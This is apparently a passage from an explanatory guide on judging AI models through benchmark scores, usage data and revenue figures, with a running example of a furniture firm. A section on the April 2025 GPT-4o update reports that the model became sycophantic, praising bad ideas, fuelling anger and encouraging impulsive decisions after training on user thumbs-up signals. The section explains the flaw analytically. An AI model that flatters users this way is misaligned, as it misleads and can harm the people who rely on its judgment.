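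Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly from 0% to 100% across a test. At a temperature of zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, so repeating the questions can't reduce the variance. That variance is three times the minimum that repeats could reach at a temperature of 1.

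### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer that tests its own model can follow all seven steps and still publish only its best results. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways researchers can inflate a result without quite committing fraud. Many can happen by accident. Leech and colleagues caution that the list doesn't show how often these practices occur, or that most reported performance is false.

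The simplest way to make a model look better is to report only the benchmarks on which it wins. Another is to compare it with a weak rival. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, for instance, it compared the model with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available.

A developer can also give its own model more tries. When Google launched Gemini, it had the model answer each question in a set of school mathematics problems 32 times and scored the most common answer. It compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. Voting can raise a score a great deal. If a model gets the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread among many different mistakes, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. But a customer who wants the same accuracy has to pay for 32 answers to each question.

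The prompt and the testing software also affect scores. Leech and colleagues report that better prompting can add about 10 points on hard tasks. Subtle differences in how two testing programs laid out the same questions lowered one Llama model's score by about 30%. Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because different models perform best with different prompts. But developers who can choose a prompt for each model can put more effort into the prompt for their own.

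Some of the gain from choosing a prompt is luck. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts on the same 200 tasks, and their results overlap about as much as those of Models A and B did. On average, the best of the ten will score 3 to 4 points above its true success rate, which is more than half the gap between A and B. Choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and publishing its score on another removes this error.

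In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much the choice of test data alone can change a ranking. They compared thirteen methods for forecasting things like sales and traffic, using thirteen common datasets, and then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. Studies in this field typically use three to six datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from thirteen.

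If a researcher chose the right three datasets, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could rank in the top three. With four datasets, the figures were 46% and 77%, and with six, 77% could still reach the top three. A method called Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could have presented it as the best on five of them. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

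The study examined forecasting methods, and it shows only what researchers could have done. Language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a developer probably couldn't make a weak model look like the best one this way. It could more easily change the order of two closely matched models, and launch announcements often make that kind of comparison.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

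Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, was built to avoid some of these problems. Visitors type any request they like, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the votes.

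Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site, then published only one score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

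To see how much this could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The company says it published its testing policy in March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as its system had room for, and tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It also points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

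LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. The margins in Cohere's test were about 21 points either way. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies and stopped while the margins were that wide, the highest-scoring copy would look about 20 points better than it was. More votes shrink both the margins and the advantage, which is why LMArena's figure is lower. They correct the score only if the site keeps collecting them for the version the public can use.

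Testing many variants has another benefit that fresh votes don't remove. If the 27 variants differ, the developer learns which one the site's visitors like best. LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models. Choosing that variant does improve the model for people who want what those voters want, but it may be no better at drafting refund letters. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply left out the point about choosing among variants. He argued that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well each developer was doing.

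Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model marks the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

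### Llama 4 Maverick

A published score may belong to a different version of a model from the one released. Shortly after Meta's 27 variants, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Maverick, a model anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's post reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place, but the score was for "an experimental chat version" and not the version Meta had released. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd.

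LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so style explains only part of its success. The 32nd place also calls for some caution, because The Decoder noted that the differences between scores were often marginal and that some older models ranked above popular newer ones. Epoch AI, an outside group, ranked the model 15th of the 101 its index tracked at the time (*Llama 4 Maverick*).

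LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers could not tell from that name that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

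Meta was also rumoured to have trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little involvement in the project. His remark doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's, because a company can use different models for different benchmarks without training any of them on the test questions.

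For a buyer, the check is simple. The name and version beside the score should match the name and version on the price list.

### Test questions in the training data

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers reach a model through training data or a live search. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. It will score 64%, four points higher than it would on similar new tasks.

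Test answers can get into a model's training data in several ways. Developers train on collections of web pages, which may include the test or a paraphrase of it. They may also train on the output of another model that was trained on the test, or on conversations in which customers typed in the questions. Leech and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single exposure to the test raised an early Gemini model's score on a set of programming problems from 74.4% to 89.0%.

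A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the software benchmark that Cognition had used to test Devin. OpenAI hired engineers in 2024 to select tasks that were fair, and developers then cited their scores on the set in many launches. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

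One problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the automatic check required a new setting that was missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description. Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone.

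The other reason was bad marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions for not using a name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score above about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, close enough to that limit that a model that had memorized answers could outscore one that was better at programming.

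OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after auditing 731 tasks and finding 30% of them broken. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also reports a separate audit, which judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

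### Standard tests and 800 people's own accounts

A clean benchmark with correct marking can still test a model under conditions that differ from everyday use. Testers usually send each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, while people who use ChatGPT or Gemini are often logged in to a product that draws on their past chats or searches.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared the two situations in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste thirteen prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the standard way.

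Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and the answers varied much more in people's own accounts than in the standard test. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in the standard test and 35% of the time for real users, and Patagonia 91% and 37% of the time. Anyone who used the standard test to predict what customers would see would have been badly wrong, although more varied recommendations aren't worse and may be what users want.

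The other four prompts came from benchmarks, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one medical question, the models gave all four possible answers across users' accounts. This result doesn't measure how much personal history lowers accuracy in general, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models already gave varying answers. The apps may also have given the models different hidden instructions from those in the standard test, so personal history may not explain the whole difference.

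Wang and colleagues studied accuracy on a larger scale by simulating ten users, adding old conversations or a personal profile to 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with these additions than without them. The spread between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public ranking. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant history better.

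The furniture firm should therefore test each model in the product its clerks will use, with the same memory settings. If the product remembers past chats, a clerk who has used it for a month to answer complaints about late deliveries may get different drafts from one who started that morning.

### Held-out tasks and outside evaluators

The most common defence against contamination is to keep test questions secret, so they can't reach a model through the public web. Benchmark builders who publish their questions can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a file for exclusion from training data. The string works only if developers look for it. OpenAI has also asked for more tests that experts write privately, including ones built from paid work.

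Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. If 30% of a secret benchmark were broken, buyers might never learn of it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private evaluators, a term it applies to any organisation that hides part of its testing process. Leech and colleagues list private benchmarks as a defence against contamination, but they also list undisclosed test data as a practice that prevents others from checking a result. Both descriptions are fair, so a reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks, the marking rule and the error rate from an independent audit, and keep the rest secret.

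Secret test questions also become less secure with use. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to Chatbot Arena receive every prompt those models answer. The evaluator then relies on the developer's promise not to train on the questions, and should replace them regularly.

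Outside evaluators have no model to sell, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI run many developers' models under the same conditions, and Epoch has also graded some by hand on tasks from its own work. But an evaluator's independence doesn't prevent developers from reporting only their best results. LMArena was independent of Meta, and its rules still let Meta test 27 variants. Singh and colleagues recommended a limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. LMArena instead planned to state openly that all developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the site would mark its score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. That addresses the inflated score, but the public still doesn't see how the other variants did.

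The furniture firm has an advantage over benchmark builders because it keeps receiving new complaints that it can use as held-out tasks. Complaints that arrived last month can't have been in the training data of a model released before then. The managers should still check whether the developer trains on what customers send it. If it does, this year's test complaints and any corrected replies the clerks type in could end up in the training data of the next model the managers want to test.

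## Reading usage figures

While the furniture firm tests its two candidates, other companies are already using the same models for their own work. The developer can't pick easy tasks for these companies, and they see the failures that a launch video leaves out. Many of them can switch to another model. A model that does well in a launch video but badly at real work should therefore lose customers, and usage figures should eventually show the loss.

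### When a choice reveals quality

Revealed preference is a sound guide to quality only if people have real alternatives, can switch cheaply, and can tell good output from bad.

If an employer licenses only one chatbot, the staff's use of it is weak evidence that it is good. Software developers have far more choice. Many buy access to models through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model. Some use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single API. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted about 250 models there in January 2025 and more than 650 by December.

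The work of switching can keep a customer with the worse model. Suppose a rival model would save the furniture firm's clerks another 30 seconds per complaint, or about 17 hours a month. If rewriting the prompts, reconnecting the order database and retesting take 100 hours, the firm needs about six months to recover that time. By then both models may be out of date, since developers typically stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that customers also can't easily take their chat histories, access permissions and links to other software with them.

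Even a clear pattern of choices can have more than one explanation. In 2025, open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet that December, open-weight models handled only about a quarter of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. Perhaps the closed models were better in ways that benchmarks missed, or buyers distrusted the cheap ones. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, and attributes the rise partly to better open-weight models. Quality was therefore probably part of the earlier reluctance. But OpenRouter had grown so fast that most of those tokens came from new work, so the rise reflects choices for new projects more than switching from old models.

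### Code that must run and advice that only has to sound right

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair of a given height, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after trying it. With a credence good, such as a doctor's diagnosis, the buyer may never find out whether it was right.

Language models combine search, experience and credence qualities. The price is a search quality, which buyers can check before they buy. Code is mostly an experience good, because users notice a mistake when the program crashes, although a security hole can stay hidden for years. Medical and legal advice are largely credence goods, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after use.

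Suppose a good model makes mistakes on 10% of tasks and a bad one on 40%, and each user gives their model twenty tasks. If users notice 95% of coding mistakes, the average user of the bad model will notice seven or eight, and hardly anyone will miss them all. If users notice only 5% of legal mistakes, two-thirds of the bad model's users will notice none. Many of them will keep coming back, so repeat use is much better evidence about a model's code than about its legal advice.

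Users' choices of price and quality are ambiguous for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average benchmark score of the models people used for each kind of work in late 2025, on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7. The average was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. People doing legal work paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Translation and legal work may need less ability, but people who can't read the target language or don't know the law may also be choosing cheap models without noticing their mistakes.

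A clerk at the furniture firm can see that a draft letter is rude or has the wrong order number, but may not know that it misstates a customer's right to a refund.

### Usage measures from weakest to strongest

1. Sign-ups count people who were curious enough to open an account. A launch video can produce a million of them before anyone has used the model for work.
2. Weekly users have at least opened the product recently, but most figures mix free and paying users as well as light and heavy ones.
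3. Tokens processed give heavy users more weight, but they also count wasted work. A model that needs three attempts at a job can use three times as many tokens as one that gets it right.
4. Share of spending shows where customers gave up money they could have spent on a rival. It favours expensive models, and long contracts can keep it high after customers have lost interest.
5. Retention is the share of a group of new users who are still active some months later. By then they have met the model's failures on their own tasks.
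6. Switching when a rival launches shows what experienced users do when they can compare the old model with a new one. If they stay although moving is cheap, the old model probably does something for them that the rival doesn't.

The order assumes that the conditions for revealed preference hold. Retention under a three-year contract is worth less than a month of voluntary spending.

Token counts and spending can show opposite leaders in the same market. In November 2026, open-weight models handled most of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the money. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost roughly seven to ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Token rankings are also a poor guide to quality. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December had a cheap DeepSeek model first with 77.8 trillion tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 fourth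 with 9.8 trillion, and a free Nvidia model ninth. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, wasn't in the top ten.

Retention figures need a definition because studies count retained users differently. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, count a user as retained in any month they are active, even after a gap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) counts an account as retained in a given week if it is active then or in any later week, up to twelve weeks after first use. It also measures retention both by model and by provider, so a customer who moves from one Claude model to its successor counts as lost in the model figures but retained in the provider figures.

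In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, the groups with the highest retention were people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of them were still using the model in the fifth month. Later groups left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that a new model solves a problem for its first users that no earlier model could, and those users then build their systems around it. A simpler possible explanation is that later users have more new rivals to choose from by their fifth month, since someone who starts four months after launch reaches it when the model is nine months old. Early users may also be keener or more skilled. The 40% retention is good evidence that the two models were useful to those people, but the gap between early and late groups doesn't prove a technical breakthrough.

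### Who collects the figures

OpenRouter's records are unusually valuable because they cover many developers' models in the same way. They list the model, price and number of tokens for each request, and outside researchers can collect much of this data from OpenRouter's website. The 2026 report draws on 3.13 quadrillion tokens.

OpenRouter's customers are less typical than its volume suggests. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its data at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Demirer and colleagues describe its users as disproportionately young, startup-oriented app developers, and report that programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens. They checked some findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which probably has more established companies among its customers but offered a narrower choice of models.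 Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of usage, which is hard to defend given its small share of the market. Their figures on what people use models for come from about 0.25% of prompts, sent by customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

Developers have much larger records of how people use their own products. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* sorted messages from its consumer plans by topic and found that only about 4% concerned programming. The first edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, also from 2025, matched conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and found that about 37% involved software and mathematical work. These studies are good evidence of how customers use each product, but they can't show whether those customers would have been better off with a rival, and outsiders can't check the records.

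Business surveys cover both companies that buy AI directly from a developer and those that get it inside other software. In a survey reported by the Atlanta Fed (2026), firms said they had spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. These answers measure adoption and intentions, and they depend on what each respondent counts as AI. They don't show which model works best.

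Payment-card companies can see actual purchases. Ramp, which issues cards to businesses, has staff who study AI's effects on firms. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ramp's Stevens (2026) asks whether companies are replacing labour with AI. Card records don't rely on people's memories, but they cover only the issuer's customers and can miss free use, large invoices paid by bank transfer, and AI bundled with other software. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of such data, warns that datasets measure different things and can lead to different conclusions.

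Investors publish market figures too, and they profit when the companies they invest in look strong. Two of the five people who wrote *State of AI* worked for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, and the other three worked for OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, publishes widely quoted estimates of business spending on models. Demirer and colleagues cite its estimate that API spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Figures from investors can still be accurate, and better ones are scarce. They are easier to judge when the publisher names its investments and explains how it chose the companies it surveyed.

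### What happens when a better or cheaper model appears

Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of leading models for about twenty days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o barely changed, so Anthropic's existing customers were upgrading. This is only mild evidence that they found the new model better, because people often move to the latest version by default. Many customers also switched when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, but demand for 3.7 remained substantial. Those who stayed apparently valued something that the benchmark scores didn't capture.

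Cheap models had a different effect. The launch of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and inexpensive but not among the most capable models, seemed to add new work without taking much from other models. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share of usage on OpenRouter within a week of its release in August 2025, but use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. Subsidised prices and free access in a popular coding app helped Grok's growth.

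A model can lose market share without losing customers. If it handles 40 of a marketplace's 100 units of work and a new model brings in 25 more, its share falls from 40% to 32% even though no customers have left. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from four leading American developers fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, while those models' weekly volume rose nearly fortyfold.

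These launch studies have no control group, so another event in the same week could explain a change in usage. Some users are also forced to switch models. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled six older models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Programs that called them had to switch to another model or stop working, whether or not their owners liked the replacement.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this understates how much buyers respond to price, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing suppliers of the same open-weight model gave 1.08, or 1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between suppliers and daily changes in each model's popularity. At an elasticity of 1.11,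 a supplier that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, and its revenue hardly changes.

Aubakirova and colleagues found a far weaker relationship, in which a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand was relatively insensitive to price. But they compared different models, so differences in quality may well have hidden much of the effect. The 1.11 estimate is also limited, because it covers only open-weight models over short periods. In addition, OpenRouter's software often picks the supplier, partly by price, so some of the measured sensitivity comes from the software.

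Most companies rely mainly on one model. On Azure in mid-2025, about half used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest used one model for more than 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues interpret the use of other models as experimentation. A well-known company on a developer's customer list may therefore have only tried the model.

### Use that grows without better answers

Usage rises when a model is bundled with software people already have or is the default option. Staff may use the chatbot in their email program because it is one click away, even if a better one is available elsewhere. Defaults also affect developers. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* (2026), a Chinese review of OpenRouter's weekly rankings, reports that a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept the old version's access point, so customers could move without changing their code. In the week to 1 November, use of the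 new version rose 43%, but combined use of the two versions rose only 22%.

Low prices attract work that customers would not otherwise give to a model, and some of that work disappears when the price rises. MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week on OpenRouter. After MiniMax began charging, the weekly figure fell to 6.2 trillion. The paid figure is better evidence of what the model is worth to its users.

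Employers can raise usage figures by requiring staff to use a model. If the furniture firm's managers require every reply to start from a model's draft, all the clerks will count as weekly users, including those who delete each draft and write their own. Counting how many drafts the clerks send with few changes would be more informative.

Automated use has made token counts especially hard to interpret. OpenRouter estimates that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, although they made only 21% of the requests. In October an average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. Most of the difference is repeated text, because an agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. Token counts also don't distinguish an agent stuck in a loop from a customer making heavy use of a model.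 OpenRouter also suggests that some customers had been "tokenmaxxing", or running up token use for its own sake, and that this was losing its appeal as they began to watch their costs.

A developer can also train a model to please its users, which may raise every usage measure, from weekly users to retention, while making the answers worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in tests but that was worse than the version it replaced. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. Willison (2025) quotes an example in which it praised an absurd business idea as genius. It could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

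During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

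OpenAI then ran its usual tests on the update, with generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group of users given the new version with that of people using the old one. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

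OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

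An A/B test can measure approval accurately and still miss this kind of fault. Suppose one conversation in ten involves a bad plan. An honest model gets a thumbs-up from 30% of the people with bad plans and 60% of everyone else, for an average of 57%. A flattering model gets one from 80% of the people with bad plans and 62% of everyone else, for an average of nearly 64%. Most of its lead comes from encouraging the people who most needed to hear an objection. Adding more users would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the test doesn't measure whether the plans were any good.

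According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, and the version called "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on how clear the warning was, but agree that staff had doubts and that favourable user data outweighed them.

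The restored version also had problems with flattery. The investigation identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had been receiving worrying emails since March, before the update. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. But that October it brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Many of them may have wanted friendly conversation for its own sake, and the warmth benefited them. The furniture firm, however, needs a model that will object when a clerk proposes the wrong refund, and the clerk's thumbs-up is poor evidence that the model will do so.

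## Reading revenue figures

Unlike someone who presses a thumbs-up button, a paying customer gives up money that could have been spent on something else. Most AI customers pay again every month, after seeing how the model handles their own work.

Suppose the furniture firm subscribes to a model for $1,000 a month and is still paying a year later. An outsider can infer that the managers think the drafts are worth at least $1,000 a month. The payments don't show how much more they are worth. At a 90% success rate, the model saves about 233 hours of clerks' time a month, so the firm might have kept paying at several times the price. The managers could also be wrong about the drafts' value if the drafts contain legal mistakes that nobody has noticed.

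A developer's revenue adds up thousands of such decisions, but the total also depends on how the company counts. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Before the S-1, outsiders mostly knew Anthropic's run-rate revenue. Willison (2026) quotes a description of the method by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic reportedly takes its sales over the last 28 days to customers who pay by use, $M$, and its monthly income from subscriptions, $S$, and calculates

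$$13M+12S$$

A run rate is what a company would sell in a year if nothing changed. A developer with $100 million of metered sales in four weeks and $20 million a month from subscriptions would have a run rate of $1.54 billion, which is 13 times the first figure plus 12 times the second. Any 28-day period contains four of each day of the week, so quiet weekends don't distort the metered figure.

Recognised revenue is the sales a company books for a period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 December for a year's subscription, the company books $100 that year and the rest the next. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports recognised revenue. The SEC doesn't vouch for the numbers, as the filing's cover makes clear, but investors can sue over false ones.

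The table compares the two measures. The recognised figures come from the S-1, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figure is unaudited and comes from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Recognised revenue | Scaled to a full year | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion | $1 billion at year end |
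| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.59 billion | $9 billion at year end |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $30 billion just after the quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in late May |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion in August |

At the end of 2025, the run rate was about twice the revenue Anthropic had booked that year. Both figures can be right, because the company had started the year selling at a much slower pace. If a run rate grows by a constant percentage from $R_0$ to $R_1$ over a year, the year's revenue is

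$$\frac{R_1-R_0}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

If Anthropic's annualized run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year, its sales for the year would have been $3.6 billion. Its actual sales were higher because its growth came early. The run rate was already $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, while steady growth would have put it at $3 billion in the middle of the year. Treating the $9 billion run rate as the year's sales would have overstated them by a factor of two.

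The $47 billion run rate is much closer to the accounts. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) dates it to late May. A 28-day window ending then is centred on the middle of the second quarter, when a growing company's sales are usually close to its average for the quarter. The run rate should therefore have been about four times the quarter's revenue, and it was within 2% of that. The same comparison for the August figure gives a gap of about 4%. A run rate from the last day of a quarter would normally be higher than the quarter's accounts suggest, even if calculated honestly.

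Growth rates need the same care. InterCapital reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. Recognised revenue that quarter was 2.3 times the previous quarter's and about 12.6 times the figure a year earlier. The 80 is probably an annualised rate, since a company that tripled its sales every quarter for a year would grow 81-fold. Anthropic's revenue less than tripled in each of the next two quarters, growing by 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

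Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, so it helps to look at dollars too. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed by either measure. Price cuts and contractual discounts were part of the reason. Anthropic estimates that they took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue compared with the second. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown about 52%. That figure slightly overstates the effect of the cuts, because lower prices probably attracted some of the usage. By the end of October the run rate had reached about $81 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the share sale.

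### A run rate after a shopping holiday

A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period, so it can mislead when that period is unusual. In early December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that advertising in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November. It had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). In her reported remarks, Friar didn't specify how many days of revenue OpenAI used to calculate the annual figure.

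A run rate can depend heavily on how many days of sales it is based on. At a $2 billion pace, the business takes in about $5.5 million a day. If OpenAI scaled up Cyber Monday alone, $8.2 million in sales that day would be enough for a $3 billion run rate. Averaging that day with six ordinary ones gives $2.14 billion, and averaging it with 27 ordinary ones, as in Anthropic's method, gives $2.04 billion. If the $3 billion came from a full four weeks of sales, the business had grown by half. Even then, January's figure will be a better guide, because brands spend most heavily on promotion in the weeks around Cyber Monday.

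Actual advertising sales for 2026 will be far lower than any of these numbers. OpenAI had announced a $1 billion run rate at the end of August, about 200 days after the ads began. If sales grew in a straight line between the announcements, the year's total would be somewhat under $1 billion.

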